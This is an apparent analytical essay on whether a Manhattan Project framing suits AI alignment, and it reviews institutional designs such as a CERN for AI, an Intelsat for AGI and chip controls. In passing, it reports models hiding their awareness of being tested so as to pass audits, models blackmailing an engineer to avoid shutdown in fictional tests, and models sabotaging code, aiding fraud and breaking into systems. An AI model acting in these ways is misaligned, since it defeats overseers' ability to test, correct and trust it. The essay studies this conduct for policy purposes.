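Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, knew what success would look like long before he knew whether he could achieve it, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. People who call for a Manhattan Project for alignment often assume that alignment is the same kind of goal. Friederich and Dung question this in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They find that people who talk about "solving" alignment often treat it as binary, a natural kind, mainly technical, realistically achievable or clearly testable. Each assumption may be false, and each affects how someone would design a programme.

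### Five assumptions about the goal

A programme can have a definite end if alignment is binary. Funders can set a date, and governments can end a halt when researchers reach the goal. But if alignment comes in degrees, somebody has to decide how much is enough for each use, and the work never quite ends. For example, misbehaving in one action in a million would be excellent for a single office assistant, but it would mean a thousand failures a day for a company whose models take a billion actions daily.

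The online essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to a happy marriage, which people maintain but never complete. One reader replied that an automated system good at this maintenance would itself count as a solution. Even if alignment is never complete, developers still face some binary decisions, such as whether to switch on a superintelligent system, and they may be unable to undo switching it on.

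A natural kind is a category that exists whatever people call it. Uranium-235 is one, so physicists in Berlin and Chicago were studying the same thing. If alignment is also a natural kind, one laboratory might discover what produces it, and every developer could use the answer. But the word may cover several things, such as honesty, obedience and willingness to be switched off, and these can conflict. For example, an AI system that obeys every order will lie when told to. A programme would then need separate teams, and someone to set priorities among them. It could still be worthwhile. Cancer is a family of diseases, and the research centres that Congress funded in 1971 were useful anyway.

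The assumption that alignment is mainly technical affects whom a programme hires. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that value judgements strongly influence experimental work on alignment, that researchers handle this badly, and that the public should help to scrutinise it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that many AI systems could cause harm together even if each was aligned. For instance, each shop's pricing software might do what its owner wants, and the combined effect could still be higher prices for everyone. A programme staffed only by engineers would probably neglect both problems. But the engineering has to work whatever society decides, because nobody can give an AI system good goals without knowing how to make it pursue any goal reliably.

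Großmann also argues that alignment is unsolvable wherever someone can specify it concretely. A general impossibility can still leave particular cases solvable. No program can determine whether every possible program will stop, but engineers often write programs in a way that lets them prove that those programs will. Developers could similarly keep to AI systems they know how to analyse, although these might be less capable.

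Like alignment researchers, the Manhattan Project's leaders did not know whether their goal was achievable. Failure would have cost the United States a great deal of money, whereas humanity could lose everything if developers build superintelligence expecting alignment research to succeed and that research fails. The people running an alignment programme therefore need to be able to report failure to somebody with the power to stop development.

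If alignment is clearly testable, funders can pay for results and use tests to decide whether a programme moves to its next stage. This approach works for some failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods greatly reduced the problems, and also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

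The researchers chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already measured them. No such benchmark exists for the harder task of supervising work that people cannot judge. Anthropic also cautions that the audits only approximate real behaviour, and that nobody had tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. A programme could use tests like these to manage its work on known failures, but not to establish that the whole problem was solved.

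Friederich and Dung's practical worry is that the framing may encourage people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. It could make a solution look like a few years' hard work, which leaves little reason to slow down in the meantime. But Nate Soares holds much the same view of the goal, treating alignment as close to all-or-nothing, and he concludes that everyone should stop building more capable AI. The framing's effect on people probably depends on how hard they think the problem is.

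### What the nuclear comparison is good for

People in Washington have mostly used the comparison to argue for speed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in the security publication War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) cites a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy and that the American government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

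She rejects the idea that releasing a model is like launching a nuclear missile, because a launch can kill millions within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale. But she does see a similarity in how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to strike first. An alignment programme could similarly limit any one person's authority over its riskiest decisions without accepting the rest of the analogy.

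*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objection in these works is to copying institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency. The reasons given are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Many of the works favour controlling chips instead, but hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nuclear technology has no real equivalent.

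Hatz argues that the analogy remains useful in three ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for thinking about rivals. It also provides warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI. They would have little time then, because ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Finally, the history of early plans for international control makes equally radical proposals for AI easier to discuss.

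Citing past programmes to make a proposal respectable is the weakest use of the record, because a respectable proposal can still fail, as the Baruch Plan did. The record is more useful as a source of warnings, though there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to find out which decisions mattered.

### Passing a test

Los Alamos scientists knew within seconds of the first atomic test that the implosion bomb worked. Passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI model is aligned, because a misaligned model may pass by detecting that it is being tested.

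*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The method that revealed them trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain real information about the activity.

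Suppose, for example, that one model in five is misaligned, and an audit passes 95 per cent of the aligned models but only 10 per cent of the misaligned ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent. If the misaligned models recognise the audit and 90 per cent of them pass, the developer sees the same result, but a pass lowers the chance only to 19 per cent.

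Researchers can learn more about a model by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, doubts that laboratory tests can show how an AI system will behave once it has real power. He imagines testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still remove him, so the test is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. A good theory of how AI systems think might help predict how a system will behave outside the test, but it would have to work the first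 time a system had real power. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at speeds near that of light after two centuries of superb predictions.

Soares's example also suggests a way to reduce the risk. Newton's theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so developers could give AI systems only tasks similar to ones the developers have already studied. An alignment programme would then advance in small steps and need staff whose job was to make its systems fail.

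### Builders with shareholders

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) thinks the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is who pays. He points to the private fortunes, risky debt and complicated finance behind AI, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Nobody knows how far markets would fall if AI development stopped, but investors could lobby against a halt even if they didn't expect a crash.

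Private ownership also changes what the head of a programme can do. Groves and Webb relied heavily on companies, but as customers, the two men could tell their contractors what to build. Frontier developers have their own money, models and paying users, so the head of an alignment programme would have to win their cooperation by contract or get a government to compel it.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examines the reasons scientists gave, in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, for continuing their work despite the danger, and finds them "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers make today. If Tallarita is right, moving AI development into a government laboratory would remove shareholder pressure but not the developers' own reasons for continuing.

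### A changing object

Physicists at Los Alamos were surprised by plutonium's properties in 1944, but once they had measured them, they could rely on the results. AI developers keep replacing the systems they are trying to make safe, so what they learn about one system may not hold for the next.

For example, Anthropic's safety training had not got worse by the time of its Claude 4 models, but it did not cover the agents the company was now building. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of this training consisted of ordinary chat conversations. That had worked well enough for chatbots, but not for agents, which use software tools and act with less supervision. In fictional tests, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

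An alignment programme therefore has to repeat old tests on each new generation of models, so it needs lasting access to them. Apollo's engineers could approve a design and control every later change, but an outside programme has no such power over a developer's next model. Besides giving researchers more time, a halt in development would let them study models that stayed the same.

### Could officials recognise a sound plan?

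Even if governments agreed to a halt, they would eventually have to decide which developers could proceed, and Soares doubts that they could choose well.

Soares can imagine a world in which research teams show that they understand today's AI by writing, by hand, small programs that do parts of what a trained model does, and by predicting strange failures before anyone sees them. In that world, several teams would develop competing theories, and officials could follow the scientific consensus. He expects instead that one developer will say its model rarely uses bad words, another that its model can't yet deceive people, and another that its AI systems will report one another for misbehaving. He expects officials to have no good way to compare these claims.

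Officials may not hear that nobody knows enough, even when that is the right answer, because a developer seeking permission is unlikely to say it. Companies that want to go ahead also have money and status, and it is hard for an official to keep refusing them without being able to say exactly what is missing.

In the discussion that followed, one reader thought Soares had the relationship between theory and practice backwards. The Wright brothers found that much of the accepted theory of flight was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved steering only once they had a good enough glider. By analogy, researchers may need capable AI systems before they can learn to control them. Another contributor answered that the Wrights understood their gliders far better than anyone understands AI, and compared machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine, whose practitioners had a few useful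 rules but little ability to explain them.

Another participant in the discussion described the problem Vannevar Bush faced in 1941. Physicists kept telling him that the bomb was urgent, but they also wanted money for their own projects, and fission was too new for him to find experts with no stake in it. He added engineers to a review committee to get realistic estimates, but they refused to give any. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

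Bush made a good decision without good estimates, so officials can sometimes decide well without them. But he could also wait for fairly cheap experiments to show whether a chain reaction was possible. Officials judging alignment plans would need equally informative experiments, which alignment researchers may not yet be able to provide.

### Is the science ready for a directed programme?

Two accounts from Anthropic in 2026 seem to disagree about how well alignment training generalises. Kutasov and colleagues found in May that some safety training carries over to very different situations. Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team (which studies what happens inside models), reported in December that alignment training often generalises poorly. He wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

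To address the blackmail problem, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system refusing temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1 per cent. But this training did little to improve the model's behaviour in a broader audit. It had mostly made the test a less useful measure of how well the model behaved.

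Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma was more successful. These conversations differed greatly from the tests, in which the AI system itself is tempted, yet with one twenty-eighth of the data they worked as well as the large set of examples and produced the best results in the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the improvement also survived later training, which had been in serious doubt.

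These results suggest that different kinds of bad behaviour may share a cause, which gives some support to treating alignment as a single property. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. But they don't fully understand why their methods work, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. They also say that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved.

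The two accounts are compatible. In May, one kind of training generalised and another did not, and Lindsey's remark suggests that failures remained common as Anthropic tried to shape its models in other ways. Researchers can find methods that generalise, but they have to try them to learn which ones do. In 1942, physicists could say that their estimate of the amount of material a bomb would need was right to within a factor of ten. Alignment researchers cannot give a comparable margin of error for their predictions of how a much more capable model will behave.

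Events after May support a cautious reading. In July, Anthropic published examples of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had removed some safeguards for those tests, and it blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security. But it also identified two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

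The interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Lindsey's team once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team. Both teams had good practical reasons, since models were already causing problems. But the kind of theory that Soares wants before anyone proceeds now gets less effort at two of the companies best placed to develop it.

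Alignment science is probably mature enough for a directed programme to fix known failures, where tests exist and results often transfer, but it isn't ready for one that promises to align superintelligence by a fixed date. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) explains why good results today don't settle whether future models will be aligned. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Aligning superintelligence looks more like cancer research in 1971 than like Apollo in 1961, and a programme would have to fund basic science without claiming to know when it will finish.

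### Which lessons still hold

Trying several approaches in parallel suits alignment even better than it suited the Manhattan Project, because researchers know less about which approach will work. But choosing between approaches is harder. Groves could measure how much uranium each plant enriched, whereas the leaders of an alignment programme may not be able to tell which approach is ahead. They would have reason to keep several going for longer, and to let people with no stake in an approach judge it. They would still need something like Oppenheimer's authority to move staff when the evidence changed.

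NASA's decision to keep its own experts to check contractors' work also applies to alignment. Nobody can inspect an AI model as thoroughly as engineers inspected a rocket stage, so a government that relied on developers' own tests would be in a worse position than NASA was.

An alignment programme can safely copy only part of Groves's habit of building before he had proof. It can order computers and train staff for research that may fail, since the worst result is waste. Mueller could test a whole rocket at once because nobody was on board. Neither precedent justifies releasing a system that people might be unable to switch off.

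The lessons of the Baruch Plan depend least on AI resembling the atomic bomb. Even if every technical detail were different, the United States and China would face the same questions in an agreement to hold back AI, including who gives something up first and what happens if the deal collapses halfway.

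## Which institutions would an alignment programme depend on?

An alignment programme would depend on institutions for seven functions, including settling questions like these. Earlier programmes suggest what goes wrong when nobody performs one of them. Not all seven have to be in place when the programme starts.

| Function | What goes wrong without it | When it has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Funding that outlasts one government | A new government or donor cancels the work halfway, as Congress did with the Super Collider | Before the programme orders anything that is useless half-finished |
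| Access to computing power and frontier models | Researchers study old systems and miss failures that appear only in new ones | Before experiments on new models, though theory can start without it |
| Security | A rival steals a model and builds on it without the precautions | Before the programme holds a model worth stealing |
| Independent review | Managers judge their own work, and warnings soften on the way up, as they did before the Apollo 1 fire | Before the first decision that could cause serious harm |
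| Authority to stop | Researchers find a danger and can only publish a warning | Before anyone trains a model that might be dangerous |
| Enforcement against outsiders | Somebody else builds the dangerous system first | Before any outsider is able to build it |
| Legitimacy | People who carry the risk but have no say stop cooperating | Before the programme asks others to hold back |

An alignment programme's work can be divided among several institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers four: one to build expert consensus, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to develop and share advanced AI, and one for safety research. Combining these roles in one institution saves time, but it can leave people checking their own work.

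### Four designs

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations, wants a "CERN for AI", a European laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research, such as how models reach their decisions and how to make them reliable. A quarter of the planned €30–35 billion is about €8 billion, some fifty times Resolution's grant.

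The philosopher William MacAskill sketched an "Intelsat for AGI" in a January 2026 note for Forethought. The United States and eight allies would jointly own a project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and eventually to build superintelligence. MacAskill is tentative about the idea and expects many of the details to be wrong.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make AGI development less dangerous if the American government takes direct control of all of it. She takes no position on whether it should.

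In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides the work among four institutions: national regulators, an international inspectorate, a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a research partnership between the United States, its allies and companies.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Centralised US project | Four institutions |
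|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU, member countries and companies | Members, who buy shares | The US government | Allied governments and companies |
| Who trains the models | The laboratory | A company under contract | The government project | Companies at first, later the partnership |
| Who can stop the work | Member governments, on major decisions | The US, and perhaps partners with kill switches | A board with powers from Congress, or staff in an emergency | National regulators |
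| Hold over outsiders | None | Access to AI products, chips and profits | Diplomacy, and control of American computing power | Access to advanced chips |

### Money that lasts

About €25 billion of the European laboratory's budget would pay for data centres. If half of that were spent on AI chips, which last about four years on average, replacing them would cost around €3 billion a year. One large grant would therefore not sustain the laboratory, and the Center wants long-term commitments like those of the original CERN.

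CERN's commitments came from a treaty, but the Center thinks a new treaty would take too long to negotiate. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for research partnerships between public bodies and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. But according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a confederation of European AI laboratories counts the treaty among the main reasons for CERN's success, because it brought political legitimacy and stable finances. A Joint Undertaking may be easier to cut than an organisation founded by treaty.

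Setting up an institution quickly in law doesn't guarantee that it will find staff either. European auditors reported that EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrators to hire them, while the Center also blames restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC chose for itself.

MacAskill's project would sell shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, the largest of which he thinks could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since shareholders would receive profits, selling shares could raise far more than grants. But it would also give members a reason to want products sold early, which is one of the pressures a joint project is meant to relieve.

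### Who holds the model?

RAND grades the security of AI models from one to five. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Level five is meant to defend a model against the most capable states, and companies would probably need help from intelligence agencies to reach it.

Under the European plan, universities and companies across Europe would do most of the open research, and in-house teams would handle anything that could help an attacker. This would spread funding among member countries without giving every partner access to the most dangerous models.

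MacAskill's proposed project would also have to protect the model from the project's largest member. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, and nobody could decrypt them unless six agreed. This would protect a stored copy better than a running model, because a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it. Half of the computing power would be in the United States.

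### Who reviews the work?

Outside reviewers depend on what a developer's staff are allowed to reveal. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), an early account, mentions reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

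The researchers give a different account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

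OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute did not stop METR from publishing a detailed report in late August, but it could make other employees more cautious with the next reviewer, as the three researchers fear.

A programme could reduce the risk of such a dispute by agreeing in writing what staff may tell a reviewer, and by letting somebody outside management decide contested cases. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar arrangement for a government project. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could complain anonymously, through a representative, to a body that had to resolve the complaint. She would also consider legal protection for people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

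Her reporting rules would rely less on individual courage. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and each time effective computing power (which also counts better methods) grew by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI's framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective computing power grew 64-fold, a developer would test six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

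Urgent warnings would use a separate channel, modelled on an American government system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. An AI project that copied this system would have to make sure the people who send warnings have no reason to hold them back.

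The European laboratory would have two independent boards of experts, one to audit whether the work served its mission and the other to advise on scaling and releasing models. Management could not interfere with the audits, parts of which would be public. Representatives of the member governments would make the biggest decisions, and neither board could overrule the governments. The Center prefers to have politicians make these decisions because AI is already political, and a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence.

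Hastings-Woodhouse instead wants Congress to give binding authority to a board of technical experts. Experts are more likely to understand a warning, but nobody elected them, and they may have spent their careers on the technology they are judging. The separate team she proposes for estimating risk would help with the second problem, because the people managing the risk would not be evaluating their own work.

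### What could the United States decide alone?

Voting power in MacAskill's project would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of them, and the other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing with the project, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

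A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries (six of the nine).

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, which counts as a major decision. Assume that countries hold all the shares and can vote with them, and that the eight allies divide their 15 per cent equally. If five allies agree, the United States has the six founders it needs but only 61.4 per cent of the votes (52 plus five times 1.875). It needs another 5.3 per cent from the three remaining allies or countries outside the founding group. With all eight allies it would have 67 per cent, which is barely enough.

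The result changes if companies buy in, because their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 67.5 per cent of those votes, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. The founders' test would still restrain it, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits that test, so under the draft the United States could deploy the model against the wishes of every other member. Counting company shares as abstentions would prevent this.

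The major decisions also include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the goals it may give a model, and changing the treaty. Starting or stopping a training run is not a major decision, and the United States could order either alone, provided it followed a scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

The partner countries would have another way to stop a training run, because leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill wants these mainly in case the United States tries to take over the project after building AGI. He leaves open whether one country could use a switch alone. If it could, a single country such as New Zealand could shut down a trillion-dollar project, but requiring a majority of the votes would leave the partners with no protection from the United States.

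### People outside the programme

Members of MacAskill's project would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 took. Inspectors would also check that the model could not automate much of AI research. Other countries that gave up frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Members would shut countries that did not give it up out of AI-related trade.

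This is a better offer than a bare demand to stop, but a country that expects to win the race or fears depending on an American project might still refuse it. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He also leaves out China because he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

To control outsiders, Belfield would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the international inspectorate had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He argues that this could work better than controls on nuclear goods, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes a similar combination of institutions. Belfield concedes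 that the case for his institutions would weaken if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing power, or across many scattered sites.

The four institutions would grow in small steps. A regulator might first require companies to announce large training runs, then to assess their risks, and eventually to get permission for them. The research partnership would likewise begin with a pilot project before absorbing others. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be running a secret training run, but the auditors would learn nothing else about its work.

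An alignment programme needs its rules, as much as its funding, to outlast one government. Small steps are easier to start, but governments can also reverse them easily. Belfield's plan built partly on President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report large training runs. The next administration revoked that order in January 2025, four months after the date of Belfield's paper.

The European laboratory would have no control over outsiders. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends that Europe also develop ways to verify agreements and, as an international broker, offer them to others.

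MacAskill's plan has the most obvious legitimacy problem, which he admits. His nine founders are unrepresentative, and he calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world's people. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent of the shares, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent, roughly half of what New Zealand would have if the allies divided theirs equally. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board, so India would have to invest to get one.

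### A joint laboratory, or red lines first?

Many people who want a "CERN for AI" have something other than the Center's laboratory in mind. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-author of the 2023 account of Davidad's plan. They include a public counterweight to commercial developers, an international institute that tests models, a source of European computing power, and a joint project to build frontier AI. The EU's scientific advisers meant a facility to help academics use AI in their own research (Science|Business, 2024).

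Segerie argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI would make the world much safer only if the leading companies paused and merged their work into it. He doubted that their chief executives would agree. He argued that without a pause, a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the companies, and that a centre that did safety research but had no enforcement powers would not change their incentives.

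Europe's record so far fits his forecast. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a new AI partnership as "akin to" CERN. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) then announced a competition to fund a single frontier model. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. The competition may produce a useful European model, but it is far from a joint laboratory that leads the field. In a comment on the blog Silicon Continent, someone who co-wrote one proposal for a CERN for AI says they no longer favour a publicly funded rival to the frontier developers.

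Segerie would start with an international treaty that sets red lines, meaning things no developer may do, then add an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The heads of leading AI companies have called for international oversight of some kind, and developers have already promised to define intolerable risks. Segerie notes that the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had settled every technical threshold, and set up an office to work on them afterwards. Countries similarly reached a general agreement on protecting the ozone layer before they set detailed controls.

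Those precedents may make the first step look easier than it is. The EU could set rules for its own market without asking China or the United States, and chemical companies could find substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. A red line on AI also needs a measurement that both sides trust, and none exists yet for many of the capabilities that worry people. Segerie's order depends on his view that what is mainly lacking is enforcement and political will, but somebody would still have to do the research during a halt. Kevin Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, recommends the opposite order.

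Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, makes a case for the merged laboratory that Segerie thinks is out of reach. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has three main reasons:

- The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer at present, and it may not be the one with the most capable AI.
- A single project far ahead of everyone else could slow down when it needed to.
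- Superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone should have some say in it and share its benefits.

One proposal has four stages and would start with a small group of companies and countries. They would first design secure chips and data centres together, though companies could share guards and a power supply while keeping their own chips. Next, they would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, pool their safety research and agree on a common policy for building more capable systems. They would wait until the third stage to combine their computing power and trade secrets to build superhuman AI. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world.

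The order of Brundage's stages partly answers Segerie's objection, because companies could take the first steps without merging or fully trusting one another. They might also prefer a joint project to strict regulation or nationalisation. But the first two stages do not require anyone to pause, and Brundage expects progress to speed up in the third. If the safety research were unfinished by then, the merger would have used up time that the programme needed. He thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present race, though he does not claim to have shown this, and he says the idea has a low "policy readiness level".

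Segerie says he would support a credible pause and merger if one were offered, so the two men disagree mostly about what is achievable. Secure data centres and better ways to test models would help both inspectors and a joint laboratory. Work on those can begin before the disagreement is settled, but a merger and binding red lines would have to wait until it is.

### What centralisation costs

Whoever controlled the only project to build superhuman AI might gain power over everyone else. Brundage suggests keeping the technology in one place and spreading control over it widely. Some decisions could require consent from many countries. Randomly chosen people could make others, because a member country with a secret project might otherwise vote to delay the joint one. MacAskill thinks an international project is less likely to lead to a dictatorship than a purely American one, but more likely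 to concentrate power than well-regulated private companies.

Bureaucracy is the drawback the Center tries hardest to avoid. It borrows from ARPA agencies, research funders modelled on the American defence agency now called DARPA. Each programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts, then have wide freedom to hire, award grants and choose partners. Programmes would end after five to seven years, and the laboratory's leaders would need the member governments' permission to add a layer of management. The Center admits that the model does not guarantee protection against bureaucracy, because it thinks DARPA itself became less effective as its bureaucracy grew.

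A central project may also try fewer ideas. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, biologists feared that the Human Genome Project's government-set goal would be too narrow and discourage curiosity. Suppose ten independent groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10). If a central project backs only the three most promising ideas, it has to raise each one's chance to about 30 per cent to do as well. More computing power and better access to models might achieve that for some experiments, but they would help less with theory. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep a separate team for each line of research and let teams merge if one looked especially promising.

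There also has to be a way to close a failing project. Brundage wants people to discuss how to wind a project down before they set it up. MacAskill would make his treaty temporary and replace it within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Temporary terms suited Intelsat's other members because they expected the American lead to shrink. AGI could instead widen the American lead, and the United States would then have little reason to offer its partners better terms.

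## How can readiness be judged before a programme starts?

Brundage says that his joint laboratory has a low "policy readiness level", a term he adapts from the scale NASA uses to decide whether a technology is mature enough for a spacecraft. Managers of large projects also use stage gates, and forecasts based on how similar projects turned out. All three methods can help in planning an alignment programme, but their inventors designed them for rockets, consumer products and bridges, and people can usually agree on whether those work.

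### Nine levels of technology

NASA began developing its scale in the 1970s. The nine definitions in John Mankins's *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) are roughly the ones that agencies around the world now use:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Somebody has described a practical use |
| 3 | Experiments or calculations show that the critical part can work |
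| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work in conditions like those of real use |
| 6 | A prototype works in conditions like those of real use |
| 7 | A prototype works in space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system has worked on a real mission |

In its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains how to apply the scale. Managers choose assessors who are independent of the programme. The assessors identify the critical technologies, which are those the system needs in order to work and that are new or used in a new way. They score the readiness of each one using test results and other documents, and managers then plan how to develop the least ready ones.

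GAO recommends that technologies reach technology readiness level 7 before product development starts. In 2005 it reported that American weapons programmes that began development with mature technologies had exceeded their first development cost estimates by an average of 9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for programmes that began with immature technologies. Programmes that rely on new technology are probably more ambitious in other ways too, so immaturity may not explain the whole gap.

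Alignment runs into trouble at level 5, because nobody can safely recreate the conditions in which an alignment method matters most.

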